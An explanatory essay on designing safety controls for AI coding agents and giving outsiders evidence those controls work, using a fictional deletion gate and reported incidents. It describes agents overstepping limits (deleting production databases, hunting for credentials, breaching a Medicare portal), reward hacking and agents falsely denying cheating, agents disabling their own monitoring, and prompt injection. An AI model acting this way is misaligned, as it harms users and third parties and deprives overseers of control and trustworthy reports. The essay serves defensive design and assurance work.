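# Separating prevention from third-party assurance when designing AI safety controls

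## Stopping a harmful action and showing that it was stopped

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, change files or call other software, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Companies use agents for work such as writing and maintaining software, and the access this work requires also lets an agent do damage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes outside checks on the leading AI companies, lists the permanent deletion of critical files among the harms that AI systems can cause without anyone intending them.

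The developer, meaning the company that builds or runs the agent, has to stop harmful actions and give people outside the company good reason to believe that it stopped them. Those people, who may be customers, insurers, investors or regulators, bear part of the risk and cannot see inside the company. The two jobs are easy to confuse because one piece of software often does some of both. For example, a program that blocks a deletion usually also records that it did so.

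### Controls and threat models

A control is a measure that keeps a risk down, and accountants have long sorted controls by when they act. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets rules for federal managers, distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event before it happens, from detective controls, which find the event afterwards so that someone can correct it. In software, detection can also happen while the action is still under way. For an AI agent, a preventive control might hold every request to delete data until a person approves it, and a detective control might be an alarm that goes off when a database suddenly shrinks.

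GAO tells managers to consider prevention first because it is generally the most cost-efficient use of resources. It adds that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how promptly the problem is then corrected. This matters especially for AI agents, because if an agent can erase a file in a second and no copy exists, an alarm may come too late for anyone to recover the file.

A threat model is a statement of who or what might make something fail, what they can access and what they stand to gain. It depends on what is being protected. A bank has to consider robbers when protecting its vault, but to protect its accounts it also has to consider a manager with losses to hide.

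### Assurance, and two uses of the word

Third-party assurance is evidence and independent judgement that together give people outside the developer justified confidence in a claim about its controls. Accountants have long used this idea. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits and reviews, describes a practitioner who gathers evidence to raise the confidence of users "other than the responsible party". ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, counts three parties to such work: one prepares the information, one relies on it and one gives a conclusion about it. A developer that publishes its own test results has prepared information, but no independent party has given a conclusion about it.

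Outsiders have reason to want that independent conclusion. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given that approach's record in other industries. They also describe internal pressure on AI companies' safety teams to sign off early so that a product can ship on time. They propose audits at four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, an auditor relies on what the company says. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company as well as honest error, but in January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

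NIST, the US standards agency, draws a similar line in its catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal information systems. It separates functionality (the features and mechanisms a system has) from assurance (the measure of confidence that they work as intended). In NIST's account, the evidence goes first to the organisation's own leaders, who need grounds for confidence as much as any customer does. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely. They want "rarely" to be quantified, for example as once in a million demands.

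Some writing on AI safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks, uses "assurance" differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sorts the measures in these frameworks into three groups. Containment measures protect a model from theft, deployment measures guard against misuse, and "assurance processes" deal with loss of control, where people can no longer monitor or correct what an AI system does. The two uses overlap, since Stelling and colleagues define assurance processes as supplying affirmative evidence of safety when the other measures fall short. But that evidence concerns the AI system's own safety, and its main reader may be the developer. From here on, "assurance" on its own means evidence and judgement for outsiders, about any kind of control.

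In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Assurance processes against loss of control were the weakest part of risk treatment, the quarter of the scoring that covers safeguards. Their median score was 6%, compared with 18% for the frameworks as a whole. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, no other company scored above 22%, and nine of the twelve scored 10% or less. For a single criterion, 10% means an acknowledgement with almost no detail.

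The companies also scored poorly on providing evidence to outsiders. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outside verification of their security measures, and each scored 25% for it. For safeguards against misuse, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company that SaferAI had helped with its framework, each scored 25% for optional external checks. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with external evaluators' findings.

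The scores measure what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with sound practices but a thin document would score too low, and one with detailed promises but poor follow-through would score too high. They also scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The results are better evidence of how little an outsider could learn from the documents than of how safe the companies were.

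### When the control and the evidence disagree

A control can work or fail, and in either case the evidence about it can convince outsiders or leave them doubtful, so there are four combinations. In each of these examples, an agent tries to delete a customer's database without permission.

| | The evidence convinces | The evidence does not convince |
|---|---|---|
| **The control works** | The control refuses. An outside examiner repeats the request on a test copy, watches the refusal and confirms that the real database is intact. | The control refuses, but the only record is a text file that the company's engineers can edit. |
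| **The control fails** | The agent deletes the database by a route that the control does not cover. The control's log lists no failures, and the customer takes it as proof of safety. | The control lets the deletion through and the company has no records to offer. The customer never relied on it and kept a backup. |

The customer with the backup loses an afternoon, but the one who trusted the clean log may lose the database, because people who feel safe drop their own precautions. ICAEW calls this false assurance and says it can come from complacency and misunderstanding as easily as from fraud. Its example is the common belief that an audit of a company's financial statements gives similar comfort about the rest of the annual report. Customers can make the same mistake with the log in the table, which may be accurate about every request that reached the control but doesn't show the deletion,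 because the deletion never reached it.

ICAEW also warns of the opposite error, undervaluing assurance, in which people have less confidence in it than the work behind it deserves. The control worked, but the customer has only an editable file as evidence, so their doubt is reasonable and not an example of this error. The remedy is a better record. Until the developer provides one, it is paying for a good control and getting little credit for it. Brundage and colleagues see a danger for the whole market if careful developers pay for safety while less careful ones spend less and make similar claims.

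### How far to keep the two jobs apart

A developer that takes both jobs seriously has to decide whether they need different designs, different owners and different threat models.

The engineering sources give no simple answer on whether to design prevention and assurance separately. NIST holds that some controls mainly add functionality, others mainly add assurance, and some support both. Bloomfield and Rushby treat building a dependable system and justifying confidence in it as interrelated. They argue that testing alone cannot support very high confidence, and that people also need to understand thoroughly how the critical parts work. That is a reason to design the system with the later argument for confidence in mind. But secrecy can bring prevention and assurance into conflict, because a developer may want to hide a safeguard's details from attackers and then cannot simply publish them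 for customers.

Choosing an owner involves a tradeoff between knowledge and credibility. The team that built a control knows it best but also has the most to lose from a bad report. An outsider has no such stake but, as Brundage and colleagues observe, often lacks the access needed to judge the risk properly.

Threat models matter because the developer can itself compromise the evidence. A team building a control worries that the agent will make a mistake or that an attacker will manipulate it. A sceptical customer also worries that the company is not being fully truthful. How much this matters depends on what the customer wants the evidence for. Brundage and colleagues distinguish audits that help someone make a private decision from audits that make a promise credible where there is little trust, and argue that a single kind of audit would be too weak for some uses or too burdensome for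 others.

### A worked example

A fictional company has a coding agent that works on its customers' software. In one quarter the agent makes 200,000 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, such as running a command or editing a file. The company uses a preventive control, the gate, to allow or refuse each destructive change the agent requests. A destructive change is one that deletes or overwrites something. Over the quarter 2,000 such requests reach the gate, of which 1,960 are authorised and 40 are not.

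| | Gate allows | Gate blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,940 | 20 | 1,960 |
| Not authorised | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 1,942 | 58 | 2,000 |

The gate blocks 38 of the 40 unauthorised changes (95%) and 20 of the 1,960 authorised ones (about 1%). The agent carries out the remaining 1,942 changes, 2 of which are unauthorised.

Nobody knows these figures in advance. Even at the end of the quarter, a plain log of the gate's decisions shows only the totals in the bottom row, 58 refusals and 1,942 approvals. A useless gate that refused 58 authorised requests and approved all 40 unauthorised ones would produce the same totals.

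A customer now asks whether the gate stops unauthorised changes. An unqualified yes would be false, because two got through. The gate did stop 95% of them, but the company has no grounds for saying so until someone has worked out which requests were authorised. It would need the same information to say that the gate decides correctly 98.9% of the time (1,978 of 2,000 requests). That figure is also true, but it makes the gate look more effective than it is, because 98% of the requests were authorised and would have had the right outcome with no gate at all.

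"We know of no unauthorised change" might also be true, but it would be equally true if nobody had looked. Accountants use similar negative statements. In what the IAASB calls limited assurance, the practitioner reports whether anything came to light to suggest a material misstatement. In reasonable assurance, the stronger form, the practitioner gives a positive opinion. But even limited assurance requires the practitioner to plan enough work to make the conclusion meaningful, and no such work supports the company's statement.

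More checking would help, up to a point. Staff could review the 58 refusals in a day or two and find that 38 were right and 20 wrong, but the two misses are among 1,942 approvals, which would take far longer to review. Even a quarter with no misses would prove less than a customer might think. If each unauthorised request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the gate would still catch all 40 by luck in about one quarter out of eight. Forty requests are far too few to support a claim close to the once in a million that Bloomfield and Rushby give as an example.

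After reviewing the refusals, the company could truthfully tell the customer that the gate received 2,000 requests for destructive changes and refused 58, of which 38 were unauthorised. It could also say that the gate allowed the other 1,942, and that the company has not established how many of those were unauthorised. The customer would have to take the company's word for this, and could not tell whether someone edited the log before counting, or whether any of the other 198,000 tool calls destroyed something without passing through the gate.

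## Listing who could defeat the control and who could defeat the evidence

The customer who asked about the gate worries that the agent might destroy something and that the company's account of the quarter might be wrong. Different parties could cause these two problems, so the company needs one threat model for the gate and another for the evidence about it.

The company can write both lists in the same way, by stating the failure in one sentence, listing everyone and everything that could cause it, and noting what each party can reach and stands to gain. For the gate, the sentence is "An unauthorised destructive change takes effect." For the evidence, it is "Someone outside the company trusts the gate more than the facts warrant." A stranger who hides an instruction in a web page may cause a deletion but has no role in the quarterly report, while a sales manager who cannot delete anything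 can still describe the gate misleadingly.

A party can belong on either list without a motive, because it could defeat the control or the evidence by mistake. For example, an agent that misreads a request might delete the wrong folder despite gaining nothing from it.

### Who could defeat the control

The most common threat to the gate is probably an agent that makes a mistake. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, covers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. Of these, 622 (17.2%) concern destructive actions and 1,566 (43.4%) concern overeagerness, which roughly means doing more than the user asked. The site rates about four in five of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. An AI classifier sorted the complaints, which remain unverified, and people seldom post about agents that behave well, so the collection is a better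 guide to the kinds of mistake to plan for than to how often agents make them.

Mistakes can also cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) cites two disasters that involved no deception. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Google DeepMind had argued that an AI model would need, among other things, the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. These cases count against that claim because each required only privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks.

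An outsider can also steer the agent with planted instructions. A coding agent reads bug reports, web pages and code comments, many of them written by strangers, and may treat a sentence in one of them as an order. The attacker needs no account with the company or the customer, because the agent already has the access the attack requires.

The list also includes an agent that pursues a goal its developer did not intend, such as finishing a task by any available route. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this behaviour in simulated cybersecurity tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The result shows what the model attempts, which is the information a threat model for a control needs. It does not show what the model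 would achieve against a working control, because AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such activity.

The last entries on the list are malicious users and employees. A user can word a request to mislead the agent, and an employee may be able to change the gate's rules. Both can try repeatedly. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security startup Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, includes contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In a November 2026 contest covering 24 models, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant.

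A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each unauthorised request had an independent 5% chance of getting past the gate, a person who made 45 of them would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. An attacker would also learn from each refusal. The company's 95% block rate comes from one quarter's requests, most of which may have been honest mistakes, so it would be a poor predictor of how well the gate stops deliberate attacks.

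### Who could defeat the evidence

A manager with a release to protect can mislead customers without lying, by advertising the true but flattering figure of 98.9% correct decisions and putting off the review of approvals that would reveal the two misses. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that pressure for speed reduces scrutiny. They add that AI-generated safety documents can appear coherent even when they aren't based on any person's real understanding. A manager in a hurry can now get a polished safety document with very little effort.

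The engineer who owns the gate may want to hide a lapse. Suppose the same engineer also decides which requests count as authorised. Relabelling the two misses as authorised would raise the reported block rate from 95% (38 of 40) to 100% (38 of 38). The log would still show 58 refusals and 1,942 approvals, so a customer who checked the report against it would find no discrepancy. The engineer might even relabel the requests sincerely, since both are borderline and easy to judge leniently. In their review of the DeepMind case, Barrett and colleagues name confirmation bias, alongside conflicted incentives, as a reason developers' own safety cases can go wrong.

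An outside assessor who wants the next contract has a reason not to search thoroughly. If the assessor draws 50 of the 1,942 approvals at random, the chance of missing both unauthorised changes is about 95%. The assessor can then truthfully report finding no exceptions, and a reader who does not ask about the sample size may conclude that there were no unauthorised changes.

The last party on the list is an agent that can write to the records or produce the test results. A company that uses AI to write its software is likely to use it to test the gate and summarise the log as well. The danger is reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task without doing what the task was for. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat in this way on ordinary tasks, as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 its results covered 20 models:

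| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one of Faisal's examples, which is close to the worked case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

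The rates vary so widely that "an AI agent tested the gate" means little to a customer who does not know which model tested it. Even the lowest rate may be too high for this purpose. If a rate of 0.8% carried over to labelling requests as authorised or not, an agent would fake about 16 of the 2,000 labels, eight times the number of misses the company is trying to find. The rate may not carry over, because Gray Swan's scenarios are whole tasks and labelling is a small, repetitive one.

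Asking an agent whether it cheated is a weak check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI found cheating by all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that detection usually depends on human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni proposes building known loopholes into the tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one.

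The company also cannot assume that several agents will provide independent evidence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. If the company's testing agents share a workspace, one agent's faked result could lead others to fake theirs.

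### The developer as defender and as suspect

The company defends the gate, and its engineers, its access to every system and its knowledge of the agent all help it keep unauthorised changes out. But the engineers and that access also give a customer reason to doubt the evidence, because whoever can repair the log can usually alter it. A customer can have this doubt without having a low opinion of the engineers.

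The difference affects what counts as a good answer. Saying that staff review the log every day is a fair reply to someone who fears that the agent will misbehave unnoticed, but not to someone who fears that the staff will alter the log.

The company's own people are best placed to list the threats to the gate, and they may need to keep parts of that list secret. To list the threats to its own evidence, the company has to name colleagues who could tamper with it, and it will be tempted to leave out the senior ones. Customers and outside examiners should therefore be able to read this second list and add to it. Publishing it carries little risk, because it doesn't explain how to get past the gate.

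An Australian case shows how much an outsider can depend on the developer's account. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending breached a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September.

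OpenAI apparently did not notice the breach for up to eight weeks. That was a failure of detection, so it belongs with the threats to the control. OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least four more weeks before the Australian government did. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed report, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. That explanation is believable, but the government still could not act on a breach it didn't know about.

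The harm seems to have been small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, described the impact as relatively minor, with no access to any individual's medical data, but the delay as utterly unacceptable. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, and it offered supporting evidence. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal within five days, but it had to start from OpenAI's own account of what OpenAI's agent had done after breaking in.

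Evidence can fail because nobody who receives it acts on it. In this case, the outsiders lost time too. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found the message the next day, and Information Age reports that word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

AI companies have begun to accept, at least in writing, that they need oversight. In September 2026, the leaders of six of them signed a safety accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord provides for an internal team to check each company's controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and a board committee to hear from both. These layers make sense only if the people who run a control may be mistaken about it or less than frank. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, and President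 Trump told reporters that the companies should police themselves.

### Both lists for the coding agent

For the fictional company, the two threat models might look like this.

| What fails | Who could cause it | What they can reach | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate | An agent that errs | Every file and database the customer has opened to it | Nothing |
| The gate | An outsider who plants instructions | Any text the agent will read, and through it the agent's access | Sabotage, or a ransom for the data |
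| The gate | An agent with an unintended goal | The same files and databases, and any route around the gate | A finished task or a higher score |
| The gate | A malicious user or employee | The wording of requests or, for some employees, the gate's rules | Money or revenge |
| The evidence | A manager with a release to protect | The choice of figures, the timing of reviews and the wording of the report | A launch on schedule |
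| The evidence | The engineer who owns the gate | The log, and the labels that mark requests as authorised | No blame for the two misses |
| The evidence | An assessor who wants the next contract | The size of the sample and the wording of the conclusion | More work from the same client |
| The evidence | An agent that keeps records or runs tests | Log files, test scripts and summaries | A task that passes its check |

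The company pays three of the four parties that could defeat the evidence, and it runs the fourth. An examination that relies on the company's word, as audits at Brundage and colleagues' lower assurance levels do, would not stop most of these parties from defeating the evidence, and neither would strengthening the gate.

### Where the lists overlap

In practice, one party can appear on both lists, and a single act can damage both the control and the evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent afterwards falsely told its user that it had not done so. OpenAI suggested that this could be a "benign"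 kind of over-persistence but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The incidents arose in internal coding tasks, and the company did not class them among its most severe, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Monitoring is a detective control, and its alerts are also a record that an examiner might later rely on. An agent that weakens monitoring, whatever its reason, both defeats a control and spoils the evidence. Suppose the fictional company's agent stopped the gate's log for an afternoon in which 100 requests arrived. The log would show 1,900 requests for the quarter, and a customer could not know that the true number was 2,000. In the real case, the agent's false denial made matters worse because it would have reassured a user who suspected a problem and asked about it.

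Employees can also appear on both lists. Someone with administrative rights might delete a customer's data and then remove the record of the deletion from the log. Listing that person twice is still useful because revoking their right to delete data would leave their right to edit the log, and vice versa.

Damage to a safeguard can also occur well before the harm that follows. In their April 2026 review, Barrett and colleagues describe "precursor pathways", in which a model now in use weakens a developer's safety infrastructure and a later model exploits the gap. The weakening may be deliberate, if the model's goals conflict with the developer's, or it may happen because staff rely too much on AI and their own checks deteriorate. They distinguish these pathways from those by which a model causes severe harm directly, and argue that a precursor can make such harm more likely and worse by weakening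 the defences that would otherwise have stopped it.

Suppose the coding agent also helps to maintain the gate's code. This quarter it loosens a rule that had caused some of the 20 wrong refusals, and the staff, who have come to trust its work, approve the change without reading it closely. The change does no harm until next quarter, when the company switches to a newer model, which overwrites a customer's backup because the looser rule allows it. A list of who can destroy data today would have missed the older model, so the company should also ask who can change the gate and who can change the habits of the people around it. Similarly, this quarter's test results might be reported honestly but no longer apply because the gate has since changed.

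Barrett and colleagues brainstormed these pathways and then worked some of them out in detail, so the pathways are hypothetical. But the October incidents at OpenAI resemble the first stage, in which an agent in everyday use weakens a safeguard. This resemblance justifies including a row in the table for any agent that can edit safety code.

The developer may also be a victim of bad evidence. In their August paper, Barrett and colleagues conclude that an attack on the assurance infrastructure can itself lead to harm. An attacker who wants a customer's database destroyed could leave the gate alone and corrupt its test results, so that the developer's own managers, relying on the same false report as the customer, keep a faulty gate in service.

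The practical way to compare the lists is to check whether each party that could defeat the control could also defeat the evidence, and vice versa. In the worked example, the engineer who owns the gate can change both its rules and its log. The coding agent could too, if the company lets it maintain the rules and write to the log. An outsider who plants instructions starts with access to neither but gains whatever access the agent has.

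## Building the control that stops the action

The first threat to the gate is an agent that makes a mistake. On 24 April 2026, such an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts of what was missing.

### A deletion in nine seconds

Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder's account. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token (a password for software) that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove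 web domains, and didn't know it could also delete any volume in the account. A single command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send it instructions, took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups in the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Railway's account is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, delayed each volume deletion by 48 hours so the customer could undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab writes that destructive changes on the dashboard also required administrator rights and, if the customer had set it up, a second login step. None of these protections applied to the agent's command.

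Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. On 1 May Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours too. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to show more clearly how much access each token gives. Crane writes that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but that the process for creating a token steered people towards the broadest kind.

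PocketOS's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing", and an earlier case supports him. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on all changes. In both cases, the agent had been instructed not to act but was still technically able to.

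### The order of measures

A developer can start by withholding permission for the action. An agent that edits code, for example, rarely needs to be able to delete a live database. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. This control requires no judgement when the agent acts, and an outsider can check it by reading a list of credentials.

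Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent chooses its own route to a goal and that different routes need different permissions, so nobody can list the exact permissions in advance. The company also has to remove credentials that the agent might find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which Anthropic's own coding agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did.

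Where the agent does need a dangerous permission, the company can require approval for each use. This works only if the person approving pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and testers may take less care in a test environment than with their own files. Still, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that the number of requests was part of the problem. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of single commands.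 People seem to review better when the agent asks rarely and about something substantial. At the fictional company, approving every tool call would require more than 2,000 decisions a day, compared with about 22 if only destructive changes needed approval.

The company can also make the change reversible, as Railway did. A 48-hour delay protects the data even when nobody can tell whether a request was authorised. The delay requires extra storage, and it only works if the agent cannot also delete the spare copy. It doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

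*Kairos* (2026), a design for a security monitor, extends the idea from deletions to an agent's actions in general. It addresses the problem that a gate which can only release or refuse an action must decide at once, often without knowing what the user intended, so it will either refuse legitimate work or release attacks. Holding the action's effect in a staging area lets the monitor decide later. If the monitor then refuses the change, it must tell the agent, because otherwise the agent will carry on as if the change had happened.

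A limit on the rate or size of actions caps the damage from any that get through. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check caught it, but a cap of ten at a time would have contained most of the damage even if the check had wrongly allowed the request. The limit has to cover size as well as frequency, since the PocketOS agent needed only one command to do its damage.

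Monitoring and interruption come last because they depend on a person or program recognising the problem in time. Lu and Bengio (2026) report in *AI Safety* that, during cybersecurity tests in May 2026, OpenAI observed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission but did not recognise the wider risk. The tests continued until security monitoring set off a broader investigation on 19 July. Automatic interruption can be faster; for example, Anthropic's coding agent has to stop and hand over to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

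### Barak's case for detection

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that detection is more important than prevention, although he also calls prevention essential. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that the alarm, not the lock, keeps burglars out of a house.

Barak is thinking mainly of people who want an AI model's help with something like a biological weapon. If the model refuses, they can look for help elsewhere, so someone needs to find and stop them. Many questions also have both innocent and harmful uses, and the model often cannot tell which the user intends. An attacker needs to get past refusals only once but has to escape surveillance every time. More false alarms are also acceptable from a monitor than from a gate, because a monitor's false alarm takes up an investigator's time but does not delay the user.

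The argument is strong for harm that takes many steps. Suppose a monitor has an independent 30% chance of detecting each step. An attacker who needs ten steps has about a 3% chance of going undetected, but one who needs a single step has a 70% chance. A weapons project also takes long enough for a late alarm to be useful. The PocketOS deletion took one step and nine seconds, and no alarm would have deterred an agent that treated the deletion as a fix for a fault.

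Even immediate detection may not help if nobody can undo the harm. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The user noticed and immediately told it to reverse the action, but it could not restore the other person's place.

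Barak's ranking therefore does not apply to a gate against deletions, unless the deletions are reversible. With a 48-hour delay, an alarm the next morning still leaves time to save the database, which is a good reason to add the delay before improving the alarm.

### The reference monitor

The gate itself has a model more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. His panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It has three requirements:

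- Every request must pass through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Recent designs apply the idea to agents. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor pauses each tool call, works out the state the system would be in after the call, and checks that state against a policy. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor blocks the call and gives the agent feedback so it can try something else. Otherwise, it lets the call go ahead.

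Getting every request to pass through the monitor is difficult because one tool call can do many things. A call to run a script may look harmless while the script deletes a folder. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore places the check at system calls, the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system. There the monitor can detect the deletion and block it while the rest of the script runs. This check would not be enough for the PocketOS case, in which the deletion happened on another company's computers and the agent's machine only sent a message. *AgentBouncer* routes network requests through a separate checkpoint for this reason. Zhou and Zhang observe more generally that a single action can affect tools, other agents and outside services.

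The fictional company's gate meets the first requirement only if none of the tool calls that bypass it can destroy anything. It fails the tampering requirement if the coding agent can edit the gate's rules.

The simplicity requirement already serves assurance. A small gate may stop no more deletions than a large one, or even fewer, but people can establish whether it works. Anderson's report says that if they can't, there is "no basis for certifying" a system as secure. It criticises one operating system of the time for having 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check. It also warns that security added to a finished system rarely works. A developer who wants outsiders to be able to check the gate should therefore keep it simple from the start.

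Many modern gates cannot meet this requirement. Anthropic's automated check is a language model, which nobody can analyse completely. One compromise is to put the absolute rules in a small program that people can check and leave the doubtful cases to a model. *Agenra* (2026) offers a small core of this kind with mathematical proofs about its behaviour, but the proofs don't cover missing rules. If the developer forgets to write a rule against deleting backups, the core will follow the remaining rules correctly and allow the deletion.

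### When the gate itself breaks

A gate is software and will sometimes crash, so its designers have to decide in advance what happens to requests when it does. It can fail closed, refusing every request until someone repairs it, or fail open, letting every request through.

Google faced this choice after an outage on 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a policy update with blank fields crashed Service Control, the program that checks whether requests to Google's cloud services are authorised and within quota. The update had spread around the world within seconds, so requests failed everywhere, and one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google decided to rebuild the program to fail open. This makes sense for the faulty code, which checked quotas, because a customer who briefly exceeds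 a quota does little harm compared with a worldwide outage.

For destructive changes, by contrast, failing closed is better. If the fictional gate broke for a day and failed closed, it would delay about 22 changes, nearly all of them authorised. If it failed open, there would be roughly a one in three chance that at least one unauthorised change went through. A delay is a nuisance, whereas a deletion may be permanent. An attacker who knew that the gate failed open would also have a reason to crash it. If the gate fails closed, the agent can still do work that doesn't need it, such as reading files and running tests.

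Refusing a request that no rule covers is also safer than allowing it. The company then learns of a forgotten rule when someone who can't do their job complains. If the gate allows requests by default, a forgotten rule may go unnoticed until something disappears.

### Where to set the threshold

The gate in the worked example wrongly blocks about 1% of authorised requests. Those 20 requests make up about a third of the 58 it blocks, because authorised requests outnumber unauthorised ones by 49 to 1.

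Suppose the gate gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. The company can make the gate stricter or looser by moving the threshold. The middle row below shows the current gate, and the other two are invented to show the trade-off.

| Threshold | Unauthorised requests missed (of 40) | Authorised requests blocked (of 1,960) | Total blocks | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
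|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 6 | 4 | 38 | 11% |
| Current | 2 | 20 | 58 | 34% |
| Stricter | 1 | 98 | 137 | 72% |

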